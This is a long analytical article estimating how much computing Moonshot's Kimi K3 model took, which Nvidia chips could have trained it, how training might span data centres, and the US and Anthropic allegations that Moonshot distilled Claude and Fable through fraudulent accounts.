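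Some people at Alibaba were reportedly disappointed that Moonshot had built a better model than Alibaba's Qwen team, which had similar resources. If the two teams' resources were in fact similar, a cluster of this size was not unusual for a leading Chinese laboratory in 2026.

Nobody has said publicly where the chips are. The location matters most if they are H200s, because reports of large licensed deliveries to Chinese companies began only in August, after K3's release. If Alibaba had 20,000 H200s working on K3 before July, they were probably outside mainland China, or somebody had brought them in without a US licence. Alibaba could, for example, have rented H200s in Malaysia and leased them to Moonshot.

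Other Hopper chips would be easier to explain, because Alibaba could have bought H800s or H20s before the US required a licence for them. For training, H800s would calculate as fast as H200s, but H20s would be less than a sixth as fast.

### The number of active parameters

The usual estimate of training compute requires the number of parameters the model uses for each token and the number of tokens it was trained on. Moonshot has published the first number.

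K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its parameters sit in small networks called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. In 92 of K3's 93 layers, the router picks 16 of 896 experts, and the other 880 do no calculations for that token. Each of these 92 layers also has two "shared" experts that work on every token.

Moonshot AI gives the number of active parameters as 104 billion. Its published design makes it possible to check this. Each of the 896 experts consists of three tables of numbers, 3,584 by 3,072:

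3 × 3,584 × 3,072 ≈ 33 million parameters per expert

33 million × 896 experts × 92 layers ≈ 2.72 trillion parameters in total

33 million × 16 experts × 92 layers ≈ 49 billion active parameters

The other 55 billion active parameters are in the parts of the model that process every token. These are mainly the shared experts and the attention layers, which carry information from one token to another.

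Estimates made before Moonshot published the weights can be badly wrong because they leave out this second group. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the days after the launch, estimated that 50 billion parameters were active. Multiplying 2.8 trillion by 16/896 gives that figure, but this treats the whole model as experts that the router could skip. An estimate of training compute based on 50 billion active parameters will be about half what it should be.

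The true figure is also high for an open model. DeepSeek's V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, less than half as many as K3, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot argued in its technical report that open-weight developers had put too little into training larger models and too much into refining models of about a trillion parameters. With K3, it tried both to train a larger model and to refine it, which took a lot of computing.

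### The number of training tokens

Moonshot does not appear to have disclosed how many tokens it used to train K3. NVIDIA's (2026) model card for K3 lists the size of the training data as "Undisclosed". Several detailed summaries of Moonshot's 47-page technical report describe the architecture, the training software and the reinforcement learning, but do not mention the number of tokens or the chips used for the main run. No summary covers every page, so the report may still contain these details. A year earlier, Moonshot had disclosed that it trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens using H800s.

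Moonshot's earlier models suggest a range for the amount of data used to train K3. Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, for a total of about 30 trillion, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). It therefore had at least that much data available when it started on K3. Larger models generally benefit from more data, so K2's 15.5 trillion tokens would be surprisingly low for K3. Thirty trillion is a reasonable middle assumption, and 50 trillion is a high one.

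### The estimate

The rule of thumb for training compute is C = 6 × N × D, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, which makes six in total.

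6 × 104 billion parameters × 30 trillion tokens ≈ 1.87 × 10²⁵ operations

With 15.5 trillion tokens the result would be about 9.7 × 10²⁴, and with 50 trillion about 3.1 × 10²⁵.

Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models and their training compute, does not appear to have published an estimate for K3. The best comparison is with K2, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations by the same formula, so K3's main run probably took about six times as many.

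Moonshot's claim that K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as K2 does not reduce this estimate, because the formula counts the operations Moonshot carried out, regardless of how good the resulting model was. As codepointer explains, Moonshot fitted curves to training runs of different sizes and found that K2's design needed 2.5 times as many operations as K3's to reach the same prediction accuracy. A model of K2's design would therefore have needed about 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations to match K3.

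### How long each source would have taken

At 40% of their top speed, 20,000 H200s would have finished the main run in just under four weeks:

20,000 chips × 990 trillion × 40% ≈ 7.92 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

1.87 × 10²⁵ ÷ 7.92 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 2.36 million seconds ≈ 27 days

The only Blackwell chips with a published number are the 256 B300s in Qingyang, which appear in the documents that Stan described and Moonshot disputes. That lease dates from after K3's release, but the calculation shows what a cluster of that size can do:

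256 chips × 2,250 trillion × 40% ≈ 2.30 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

1.87 × 10²⁵ ÷ 2.30 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 81 million seconds ≈ 2.6 years

The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of tokens, and for the possibility that Alibaba's chips were H20s.

| Chips | 15.5 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens | 50 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H200s or H800s | 14 days | 27 days | 46 days |
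| 20,000 H20s | 93 days | 181 days | 301 days |
| 256 B300s | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |

Neither Kratsios nor The Information's sources gave a number of chips, so it is impossible to work out a training time for the GB300s in Thailand or the Blackwell servers at the two Chinese firms. But the calculation also works in reverse. To finish the main run in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, Moonshot would have needed this many GB300s:

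1.87 × 10²⁵ ÷ (7.8 million × 2,500 trillion × 40%) ≈ 2,400 chips

That is 34 racks. With B300s, Moonshot would have needed about 2,700 chips, in 335 eight-chip servers. The Information's sources said neither of the two Chinese firms had enough Blackwells to train K3. If each had 1,000, for example, training would have taken about four months even on both clusters together, assuming Moonshot could connect them without losing speed.

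The 40% assumption could be too high or too low. Models with many experts are hard to train efficiently, because the router may send far more tokens to some chips than to others, and the rest have to wait. Moonshot wrote software called MoonEP to give every chip the same number of tokens at every step. If the chips still reached only 25% of their top speed, the main run would have taken 44 days on 20,000 H200s. But H200s and H800s do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, so Moonshot could have saved time by using 8-bit numbers for part of the work.

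### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only one successful run, and it leaves out some of the work within that run. A company also uses computing for experiments beforehand, runs that fail, and further training afterwards.

**Attention over long texts.** In 24 of K3's layers, the model compares each token with every earlier one, and the formula leaves out these comparisons. For a text of 8,000 tokens, they add only a few per cent to the total. For a text of a million tokens, they would take more operations than everything the formula includes. Moonshot AI increased the length of the training texts from 8,000 to a million tokens in four stages. If it used the longest texts only briefly at the end, as developers usually do, leaving out the comparisons changes the total little. The other 69 attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which needs fewer operations because it keeps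 a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens.

Moonshot's experiments for K3 took computing that K3's own total does not include. In October 2025 the company released Kimi Linear, a complete model with 48 billion parameters, to test the new attention method on a smaller scale. It also trained the series of models behind its efficiency curves. For the part of K3 that processes images, it compared two methods and found that the usual one, starting from an existing image model, made training less stable.

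Chips break down during long training runs, and sometimes the model's predictions suddenly get worse. The team then goes back to an earlier saved copy of the model and repeats the work. Moonshot reported that K2's main run had no such sudden declines. The published summaries of the K3 report do not include how often they happened in K3's training.

**Reinforcement learning** is probably the largest omission. Moonshot trained nine complete versions of K3, one for each combination of three subjects (general tasks, coding, and work as an agent) and three levels of reasoning effort. It then trained a final model to combine their abilities. Across training and evaluation, it created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where the model could run commands.

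The number of sandboxes allows a very rough estimate. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes about six more, for a total of eight. Suppose that each sandbox stood for one attempt at a task, and that an attempt averaged 50,000 tokens:

51.2 million attempts × 50,000 tokens × 8 × 104 billion parameters ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 11% of the main run. But if the average was 500,000 tokens, reinforcement learning took slightly more computing than the main run. An average that high is possible for a model that works on long programming jobs. Some sandboxes were copies that Moonshot used only for scoring, and some attempts needed no sandbox at all, so the true figure could lie outside this range. Chips also generate text less efficiently than they train on it, so each of these operations would have taken longer.

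Epoch AI has compared the cost of final training runs with total spending on research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. No such spending figures are available for Moonshot. If all the work on K3 outside the final training run took twice as much computing as the run itself, the total would be about 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 82 days on 20,000 H200s. Epoch AI assumes that companies use the computing for a model several months before they release it, which would put most of the work on K3 in the first half of 2026 or earlier.

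### Whether K3 needed Blackwell chips

If Alibaba's chips were H200s or H800s, and Moonshot could use most of them, it did not need Blackwells to train K3. Those chips could have done all the work in a few months, even with generous allowances for experiments and reinforcement learning. Adding 2,000 B300s for the main run would have shortened it from 27 days to 22, which would hardly have changed when Moonshot could release the model.

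The answer would change much more if Moonshot had used H20s. The main run alone would have taken about six months on 20,000 of them, and adding the same 2,000 B300s would have cut that to about ten weeks. Both figures for a mixed cluster assume that Moonshot could combine old and new chips without losing any speed, which is optimistic.

Moonshot had little time for a six-month main run. It released Kimi Linear, which tested the new attention method, less than nine months before K3. In between, it had to adapt the method, decide on the rest of the design, complete the main run, train nine versions with reinforcement learning and combine them. Some of this work could have overlapped, but a six-month main run on H20s would have left less than three months for everything else, unless Moonshot used fewer tokens than the middle assumption or had other chips as well.

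Moonshot may also have used part of the Alibaba cluster to run its earlier models for paying customers, which it had to do throughout this period. If half of the 20,000 chips were used for that, the main run would have taken 55 days on H200s or about a year on H20s.

So the case for Blackwells depends mostly on a fact that Alibaba has refused to disclose. Moonshot also reportedly ran K3 for users on H20s, and it used them for some of its own tests. At least part of the Alibaba cluster could therefore plausibly have consisted of H20s, although Bloomberg's sources said otherwise.

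Blackwells could have been useful for reinforcement learning whichever chips Alibaba supplied. According to codepointer, Moonshot's technical report states that a reinforcement learning experiment with texts of up to a million tokens can run on a few hundred chips. A few hundred B300s in a Chinese data centre would be enough for one such experiment, though they would be almost useless for the main run. A company could therefore put each of the nine versions on its own small cluster, and the clusters would need to exchange little data. Blackwells also have more memory than Hopper chips and read from it faster, which helps when a model is generating text.

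This would fit both The Information's report that Moonshot trained K3 on chips "including" Blackwells and Bloomberg's report of a large Hopper cluster. But it is only one way to reconcile the two reports, and no published source says which chips did which part of the work.

### The number formats

K3's published weights use MXFP4, a four-bit number format that Blackwell chips handle especially well, which might look like evidence that Moonshot trained the model on those chips. Activations, the intermediate results that pass from one part of the model to the next, use an eight-bit format, MXFP8. In both formats, each block of 32 numbers shares a scale factor, so a few bits per number can represent very large values in one block and very small ones in another.

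Blackwell chips can multiply numbers in these formats directly. Hopper chips have no circuits for four-bit arithmetic, so software on an H200 must first convert the weights to a wider format. The conversion takes some time, but the smaller files are still an advantage.

Moonshot used the formats only from supervised fine-tuning onward. In that stage, which follows the main training run, a model learns from examples of good answers. The formats therefore don't show what chips Moonshot used for the main run, which probably took a large share of the computing.

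Even in the later stages, Moonshot did not need Blackwells to use MXFP4. It used quantization-aware training, in which software rounds the weights to values that the four-bit format can represent, runs the model with the rounded weights, and applies the corrections to a more precise copy of the weights. The model learns to work well despite the rounding. This method works on any modern AI chip, because wider formats can also represent the rounded values.

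The speed advantage of Blackwell would have been limited as well. In Moonshot AI's published configuration file, only the experts that the router chooses between have four-bit weights. The attention layers, the shared experts and several smaller parts use more precise numbers. By the calculation above, only about 49 billion of the 104 billion active parameters are in MXFP4. A Blackwell chip also multiplies four-bit weights by eight-bit activations at its eight-bit speed, so K3 does not benefit from the four-bit speeds that Nvidia advertises.

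Moonshot AI said in its launch post that it chose MXFP4 and MXFP8 for "broad hardware compatibility". This is believable, because both formats belong to an open standard that AMD, Intel, Nvidia and other companies published in 2023. Nvidia introduced its own four-bit format, NVFP4, with Blackwell. Choosing NVFP4 would have been a stronger sign that Moonshot had Blackwell chips in mind, though still mainly for inference.

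Huawei and Alibaba Cloud supported K3 as soon as the weights came out, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026). Huawei supported it on its Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Moonshot had a commercial reason to choose a format that would work for as many such companies as possible, whatever chips it had used itself.

### Clues in Moonshot's software and Nvidia's model card

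Moonshot's published software is better evidence of which chips it used than the number formats are. MoonEP, the program that spreads tokens evenly across the chips, moves data over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between chips, and Moonshot wrote it with Nvidia's programming tools. Moonshot used MoonEP for the main training run, so that run very likely took place on Nvidia chips and not on Huawei's.

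The software gives less evidence about which generation of Nvidia chips Moonshot used. NVLink connects the eight chips in a Hopper server as well as the 72 in a GB300 rack. FlashKDA, Moonshot's code for the new attention method, requires a Hopper chip or newer. Its central calculations use instructions that date back to the A100, from the generation before Hopper, which makes the code easier to move between generations. One would expect this from a team with many Hopper chips. But the code also runs on Blackwell, and Moonshot has not published the part that calculates how to adjust the model during training.

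In its launch post, Moonshot said it had demonstrated K3's programming skill by having it speed up kernels, the small programs that do the basic calculations on a chip. The kernels came from K3's own design and ran on H200s and another manufacturer's processors. Moonshot also wrote that an early version of K3 had done most of the team's kernel work late in the model's development. Companies usually tune kernels for the chips they use every day, so this mildly supports Bloomberg's sources, who said that Moonshot had H200s. It does not show how many Moonshot had or who supplied them.

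Nvidia's model card for K3 has misled some readers because it lists a banned chip, the "Grace Blackwell GB300x8", under "Test Hardware". The entry records the hardware for inference tests, which Nvidia could run on its own GB300s. It appears next to vLLM and Dynamo, two programs for running finished models. The card is for a trial service on Nvidia's website and is dated August 20, more than a month after K3's release.

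The card also lists only Blackwell under "Supported Hardware", although K3 runs on older chips too. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* is a user's account of running it on two servers' worth of H200s. The 16 chips together have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold K3's 1.56 terabytes of files.

### Why the finished weights do not identify the chips

Anyone can download K3's weights, but nobody is known to have a reliable way to tell from them which chips were used in training. The weights are 2.8 trillion numbers, and an H200 and a B300 that carry out the same training steps on the same data will produce nearly the same numbers.

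Training the same model on different generations of chips would not give identical results. The chips may add up long lists of numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and these differences grow over a long training run. But differences from many other causes also grow, such as the order of the training data or the random numbers that the model started with. To separate the effects of the chips from these other effects, an investigator would need Moonshot's data, software and settings, and would have to repeat a training run that takes weeks on thousands of chips.

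Moonshot also rounded the experts' weights to four bits, which removes still more information. A four-bit number has only 16 possible values, so many weights that differed slightly after training on different chips would end up the same in the published files.

The records of the training run would be far more useful than the model for identifying the chips. Training software usually logs the type and number of chips, the speed of each step and every breakdown, so an investigator with those logs could tell within minutes whether Moonshot had used Blackwells. Technical signs of American chips, like those that US officials expected DeepSeek to remove, would be easier to find in logs, settings or carelessly published code than in the weights. Nobody has publicly reported finding such signs for K3.

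## Training one model across several data centres

Moonshot reportedly had to connect eight-chip Blackwell servers across data centres because neither of its two Chinese suppliers had enough chips. Companies have trained models this way, but it takes either a very fast connection between the sites or a training method in which the sites rarely exchange data. Using each site for a separate job, such as reinforcement learning, is much easier.

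### Connections inside and between data centres

Chips in a cluster exchange data over several kinds of connection. Network speeds are usually given in bits per second. A byte is eight bits, so a 400-gigabit link carries 50 gigabytes (GB) a second.

| Connection | What it links | Typical speed in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 8 chips in a B300 server, or 72 in a GB300 rack | 900 GB per second for each chip |
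| Data centre network | Servers in one building | 50 to 100 GB per second for each chip |
| 400-gigabit fibre link | Two separate sites | 50 GB per second, shared by all the chips |

The network inside a data centre is fast because every chip has its own connection, as in Moonshot's K2 cluster. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model unrelated to Moonshot's K2, describes a cluster of H200s with the same arrangement. Each chip's connection carries 400 gigabits per second, and there are enough switches for all the servers to send at full speed at once.

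The chips at each site have to share the connection to other sites. If 1,350 chips shared a single 400-gigabit-per-second link, each would get about 37 megabytes a second, roughly 24,000 times less than over NVLink. Distance also adds a delay that no equipment can shorten, because light in optical fibre takes about five thousandths of a second to travel 1,000 kilometres.

### How a training run is divided

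Developers usually combine several ways of dividing the work, and each sends different data over the network.

In **data parallelism**, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes different texts. At the end of each step, the groups add up their gradients, the numbers used to correct each parameter, so that every copy changes in the same way. The amount of data they exchange at each step depends on the size of the model, not on how much text they have processed.

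In **pipeline parallelism**, each group of chips holds some of the model's layers. It passes its results for each token to the group with the next layers, and corrections later travel back the same way. The last group is idle until the first results arrive, so developers feed in the text in small pieces to shorten the wait, though some idle time remains. *K2-V2* recommends that developers consider training without pipelines if the chips have enough memory and the model processes relatively little text per step.

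**Expert parallelism** spreads the experts in each layer across different chips. K3 sends every token to 16 experts in each of 92 layers and then collects the results, so the chips exchange data constantly.

Moonshot divided K2's layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread each stage's experts over 16 chips, so one copy of the model occupied 256 chips. It could add more copies through data parallelism. *Kimi K2* says Moonshot wanted a layout that worked for any multiple of 32 servers because the number of available chips often changes during training. Such a layout would also be useful to a company that rented servers from several suppliers.

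Moonshot kept the expert groups as small as it could so that the chips could finish sending tokens while they were still calculating something else. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, derive a formula for how hard this is. Leaving out a small correction for tokens that stay on the same chip, it is:

communication time ÷ calculation time = (P × F) ÷ (6 × m × B)

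P is the number of bytes sent per number, counting both directions. F is the chip's calculating speed, m is the inner width of an expert (3,072 in K3) and B is the connection speed. For a B300 running at 40% of its top speed and sending two bytes per number each way, the ratio is about 0.2 over NVLink and 3.9 over a 400-gigabit connection. The chips can easily exchange data over NVLink while they calculate, but over the 400-gigabit connection they would spend most of their time waiting, even inside one building.

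### A worked example with two sites

Suppose that Moonshot had 2,700 B300s, about the number it would need to finish the main run in 90 days, and put half of them at each of two sites joined by one 400-gigabit link. K3's batch size, the amount of text processed in each step, does not appear in the published summaries. K2's was 67 million tokens. With the same batch size, the calculations for one step of K3 would take about 17 seconds:

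6 × 104 billion parameters × 67 million tokens ÷ (2,700 × 2,250 trillion × 40%) ≈ 17 seconds

**Data parallelism.** Each site adds up its own gradients first, so only one full set has to cross the link in each direction. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per gradient:

2.8 trillion × 2 bytes = 5.6 terabytes

5.6 terabytes ÷ 50 GB per second = 112 seconds

If the chips waited for every exchange, a step would take 129 seconds instead of 17, and the 90-day run would take about 22 months. To complete the exchange in 17 seconds, the sites would need a connection of about 2.6 terabits per second (seven 400-gigabit links), which is less than the network capacity of one eight-chip server in the K2 cluster.

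**Pipeline parallelism.** In an ordinary model of K3's width, the first site would send the second one vector (a list of numbers) of length 7,168 for each token:

7,168 × 2 bytes ≈ 14 kilobytes per token

14 kilobytes × 67 million tokens ≈ 0.96 terabytes, or 19 seconds

A pipeline therefore looks like the better choice for distant sites. It needs about a sixth of the bandwidth, and the delay matters little because the second site can work on one piece of text while the next is on its way.

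In most models, each layer adds its result to a running total, and the next layer needs only that total. K3 instead uses Attention Residuals, which let a layer weight the results of earlier parts of the model separately. Moonshot grouped the layers into blocks of up to 12 to limit the data sent between chips. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026) explains that sending the separate results of all 93 layers would have been too much, and that grouping them leaves nine sources, including the model's original representation of the token.

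If Moonshot split K3 after the 48th layer, the second site would need the original representation and the results of four blocks:

5 × 14 kilobytes ≈ 72 kilobytes per token

72 kilobytes × 67 million tokens ≈ 4.8 terabytes, or 96 seconds

The pipeline would then save very little compared with exchanging gradients. With a batch of more than about 78 million tokens, it would send more data than data parallelism, because pipeline traffic grows with batch size. An uneven split would reduce the traffic. If the first site held only the first 12 layers, it would send two vectors per token, which would take 38 seconds. This split would suit a small supplier working with a much larger one.

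With **expert parallelism**, if each site held half of the experts, a token would need an average of eight experts at the other site in every layer. K3 compresses the vectors it sends to experts to half their normal width, about 7 kilobytes each, but the link would still have to carry about 700 terabytes in each direction per step, which would take almost four hours. If the sites combined all the copies of a token into one, the transfer would still take about half an hour.

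| Split between the two sites | Data per step, each way | Time on one 400-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 5.6 TB | 112 seconds |
| Pipeline, ordinary model | 0.96 TB | 19 seconds |
| Pipeline, K3 split halfway | 4.8 TB | 96 seconds |
| Expert parallelism | about 700 TB | almost 4 hours |

So experts would have to stay within one site, and preferably within one server. Moonshot could use either pipeline or data parallelism for the long-distance link. Data parallelism has the further advantage that the sites do not have to exchange data at every step.

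### Experiments with distant sites

Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. It used data parallelism between large groups of its own chips and exchanged gradients at every step, over a private network that few companies could match. Google did not publish the distances between the data centres or how much splitting the work slowed training.

In 2025, Nvidia reported training Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at more than 96% of the speed it would have had in one place. K3 would be harder to train this way. Nemotron uses all its parameters for every token, while K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters but has gradients for all of them. For the same batch size, K3 would have to send about 27 times as much gradient data per calculation as Nemotron.

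Other researchers have reduced how often the sites communicate. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one such method, DiLoCo, in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then average the changes. In the team's experiments, eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less often than usual and produced an equally good model. The models were tiny by today's standards, with at most 400 million parameters.

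In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 servers across three continents. The servers synchronised every 100 steps and sent 8-bit numbers to save bandwidth. They spent 96% of the time calculating when they were all in the United States, and 83% when they were spread around the world.

In the two-site example, synchronising K3 every 100 steps would add 112 seconds to about 29 minutes of calculation, a slowdown of 6.5%, so one 400-gigabit link would be enough. However, the copies could drift apart between exchanges and make the final model worse. INTELLECT-1 is 280 times smaller than K3 and has no separate experts, so its success is weak evidence that the method would work for K3. A company might not want to risk months of computing for its most important model on this method.

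### What Moonshot has disclosed about K3's training

The abstract of Moonshot AI's technical report mentions "perfectly balanced expert-parallel training". The programmer Tim Rots has written an independent version of K3's design, and according to his list of its components, Moonshot used all three kinds of parallelism to train the model. Moonshot also divided very long texts among several chips, and it saved memory on the AI chips by keeping each chip's share of the gradients in the servers' ordinary memory.

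To limit the extra pipeline traffic from Attention Residuals, Moonshot has each chip keep the block results it has already received, so each stage sends on only the new ones. This reduces traffic because each chip holds several separate slices of the model, and a token passes through the same chips more than once. For a pipeline with four stages and four slices per stage, Chen and colleagues' formulas give 54 units of traffic with this method and 120 without it. They report that Attention Residuals slowed pipeline training by 4% on Moonshot's normal training system. A slow link between sites could make the slowdown much worse.

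The optimizer, the method that turns gradients into corrections, could have been another source of traffic. Moonshot uses Muon, which has to process a whole table of parameters at once, so chips that each hold part of a table must first bring the parts together. *Dion3* (Amsel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that Moonshot's combination of pipeline and expert parallelism largely avoids this. The combination would also work between two sites, as long as no table was split between them.

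Two other parts of the design assume that the chips communicate at every step. MoonEP balances the load by copying busy experts to other chips over NVLink during a step. In a B300 server, NVLink connects only the eight chips inside. K3 also adjusts its router after every step using counts from all the chips, according to codepointer. The counts are small enough to send over a long distance, but sites that synchronised only every 100 steps would need another way to keep their routers consistent.

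The published summaries do not give the number of pipeline stages or the network speed, and they do not mention training at more than one site.

### Work that separates easily

Much of the work on a new model does not need a fast link between data centres. In reinforcement learning, the model can attempt tasks at a remote site, which sends back the results as text. An attempt of 50,000 tokens takes up about 200 kilobytes. The site also needs an updated copy of the model from time to time, which a 10-gigabit connection could deliver in about 21 minutes.

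Moonshot's method also tolerates some delay. When enough attempts have finished, the system pauses the rest, updates the model and lets the unfinished attempts continue with the new version. A site using a slightly outdated version of the model would therefore not be a serious problem.

A small cluster can also do all the training for a reinforcement learning run on its own. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running AI models, trained a small add-on to K3 and generated the attempts on the same chips. K3's score on a mathematics competition rose from 43.3% to 76.7% in 12 hours. Training all of K3's parameters, as Moonshot did, takes far more memory.

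Moonshot could also have combined its nine specialised versions of K3 without moving much data. The final model generated its own answers, and the matching specialised version calculated how likely each token was. A specialised version at another site would have needed to return only about one number per token.

Synthetic data is even simpler to produce remotely. For K2, Moonshot had a model rewrite some of the training texts in different styles. Each server can do this work without waiting for the others. A trillion tokens of rewritten text would take up about 4 terabytes, which is less data than a single exchange of K3's gradients.

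Small experiments need little hardware. Moonshot trained a series of small models to choose K2's design. The largest runs in one comparison took 9 × 10²⁰ operations each, and one eight-chip B300 server could complete one of these runs in about 35 hours.

### Whether the main run used several sites

Moonshot would not have had to split one copy of K3 between its two suppliers to fit it in memory. K3 needs 17 terabytes, slightly less than the memory of eight B300 servers, so a supplier with 16 servers could probably have held a complete copy and the intermediate results. Moonshot would have needed both suppliers for speed, and data parallelism would have been the natural way to combine them.

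The connection between data centres is the main obstacle. A pair of optical fibres can carry the 2.6 terabits per second in the example, so two data centres in the same city could be linked at that speed if their owners agreed and someone paid for the equipment. Connecting two sites in different provinces would cost much more. Nobody has reported where the suppliers' data centres are or what links them.

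The arrangement is therefore technically plausible for the main run, especially if Alibaba's chips were mostly H20s. If they were H200s, Moonshot more likely used the Blackwell servers for side work such as reinforcement learning.

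## The accusation that Kimi K3 was built by copying American models

In his post of July 22, 2026, which also covered chips, Michael Kratsios mainly accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. Distillation can replace some of the computing that a developer needs late in training, so Moonshot may have needed fewer chips if the accusation is true. There is fairly good evidence that Moonshot trained on answers from Claude, the family of models that includes Fable, but the evidence that it used Fable itself for K3 is much weaker.

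### How distillation works

The model that learns is called the student, and the usually stronger model that it learns from is the teacher. When the teacher belongs to another company, the process usually goes roughly like this:

1. The developer writes prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as fixing faults in a program.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. If the teacher works as an agent, the developer also saves each command it gives and each result it gets back.
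3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code and keeping only what works.
4. It trains the student to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time. Each correction makes the teacher's choice of token a little more probable.

A developer that owns the teacher model can also use its token probabilities, which contain more information than the text alone. Moonshot did this when it combined the nine specialised versions of K3, so K3 is partly a product of distillation whether or not Kratsios is right.

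Developers can use a teacher model in other ways. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies collecting tasks from Claude for their own reinforcement learning, and alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers.

The saving in computing comes mainly from not having to search for good answers. Suppose that K3 can solve a hard programming task only once in 100 attempts, and that each attempt takes 50,000 tokens. Using the same rules of thumb as for K3's training:

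100 attempts × 50,000 tokens × 2 × 104 billion parameters ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁸ operations to find a solution

50,000 tokens × 6 × 104 billion parameters ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations to learn from it

Finding the solution takes about 33 times as much computing as learning from it. If Fable solved the task at the first attempt, Moonshot could buy the answer for about $2.50 at Fable's list price, and the computing to find it would run on Anthropic's chips. Moonshot would save less computing this way as K3 improved. If K3 could already solve the task half the time, finding a solution would take less computing than learning from it.

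Distillation works best for skills that the prompts cover and the answers show in full, such as using tools, laying out a web page or working through a proof. It works poorly for broad knowledge, which a model gets mostly from the trillions of tokens in its main training run. The student model also learns little about subjects that the teacher model refuses to discuss.

Some commentators thought they saw this last effect in K3. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed a theory that K3 was weak at hacking because Fable refuses such tasks. But testers disagreed about whether K3 was weak. One found it strangely poor at hacking, while another placed it near GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

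### Legitimate distillation and breach of terms

Distillation is legal in itself. AI companies often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and some let outsiders do it too. DeepSeek's licence for its R1 model expressly allows other developers to train on the model's outputs, according to 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. Kratsios wrote in his post that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, Quartz reported. He objected to distillation that was large-scale, covert and "aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology".

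Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It accuses Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to get access, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) framed the accusations as a question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. A breach of terms is normally a contract dispute. Theft of trade secrets would be harder to prove because Anthropic's service supplied the answers for payment. Using false identities, however, could support a fraud claim.

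### What Kratsios and Anthropic alleged

Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" to distill US models on a large scale. He said the platform let Moonshot switch quickly between several ways of accessing the models to avoid detection. He published no evidence for this claim or for the one about the chips. On the day of his post, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

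Moonshot had faced similar accusations before. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April, the State Department ordered its diplomats to draw attention to alleged copying by Chinese companies, including Moonshot, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot tapped Anthropic’s Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026).

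Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot. It said the company had used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made it harder to tell that they belonged to one operation. The requests concentrated on coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision and computer control. Later, Moonshot allegedly tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. These are especially useful for training another model because they show how to reach an answer.

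Anthropic said it had identified Moonshot because request metadata, the technical information sent with each request, matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is fairly specific evidence, and Anthropic is in a good position to see it. But Anthropic did not publish the metadata, competes with Moonshot, and has long supported export controls.

The February post also describes how a company could switch between methods of access, as Kratsios later alleged. Resellers run large networks of accounts on Anthropic's service and on other companies' clouds. When Anthropic closes one account, the reseller opens another. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from ordinary customers.

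Anthropic made a different accusation on September 10, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It said that over ten days Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, mostly to the Opus models, and had shown the customers Claude's answers. 林 points out that this is not distillation, because Claude answers the customer directly and no other model has to be trained. But Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot saved some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning for training. 林 does not date the ten days, so it is unclear whether any of this material could have gone into K3.

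### Whether Moonshot had time to use Fable

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It withdrew the model on June 12 because of US export controls and restored it on July 1. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, so it could have collected Fable's answers for about three days in June and 15 days in July.

Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, mocked the accusation by joking that developing a frontier model in the 15 days from July 1 to July 15 would be a Guinness world record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Kratsios had alleged only that Moonshot used Fable in developing K3. The joke would be a good answer if he had claimed that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable. Xia's count also left out the three days in June.

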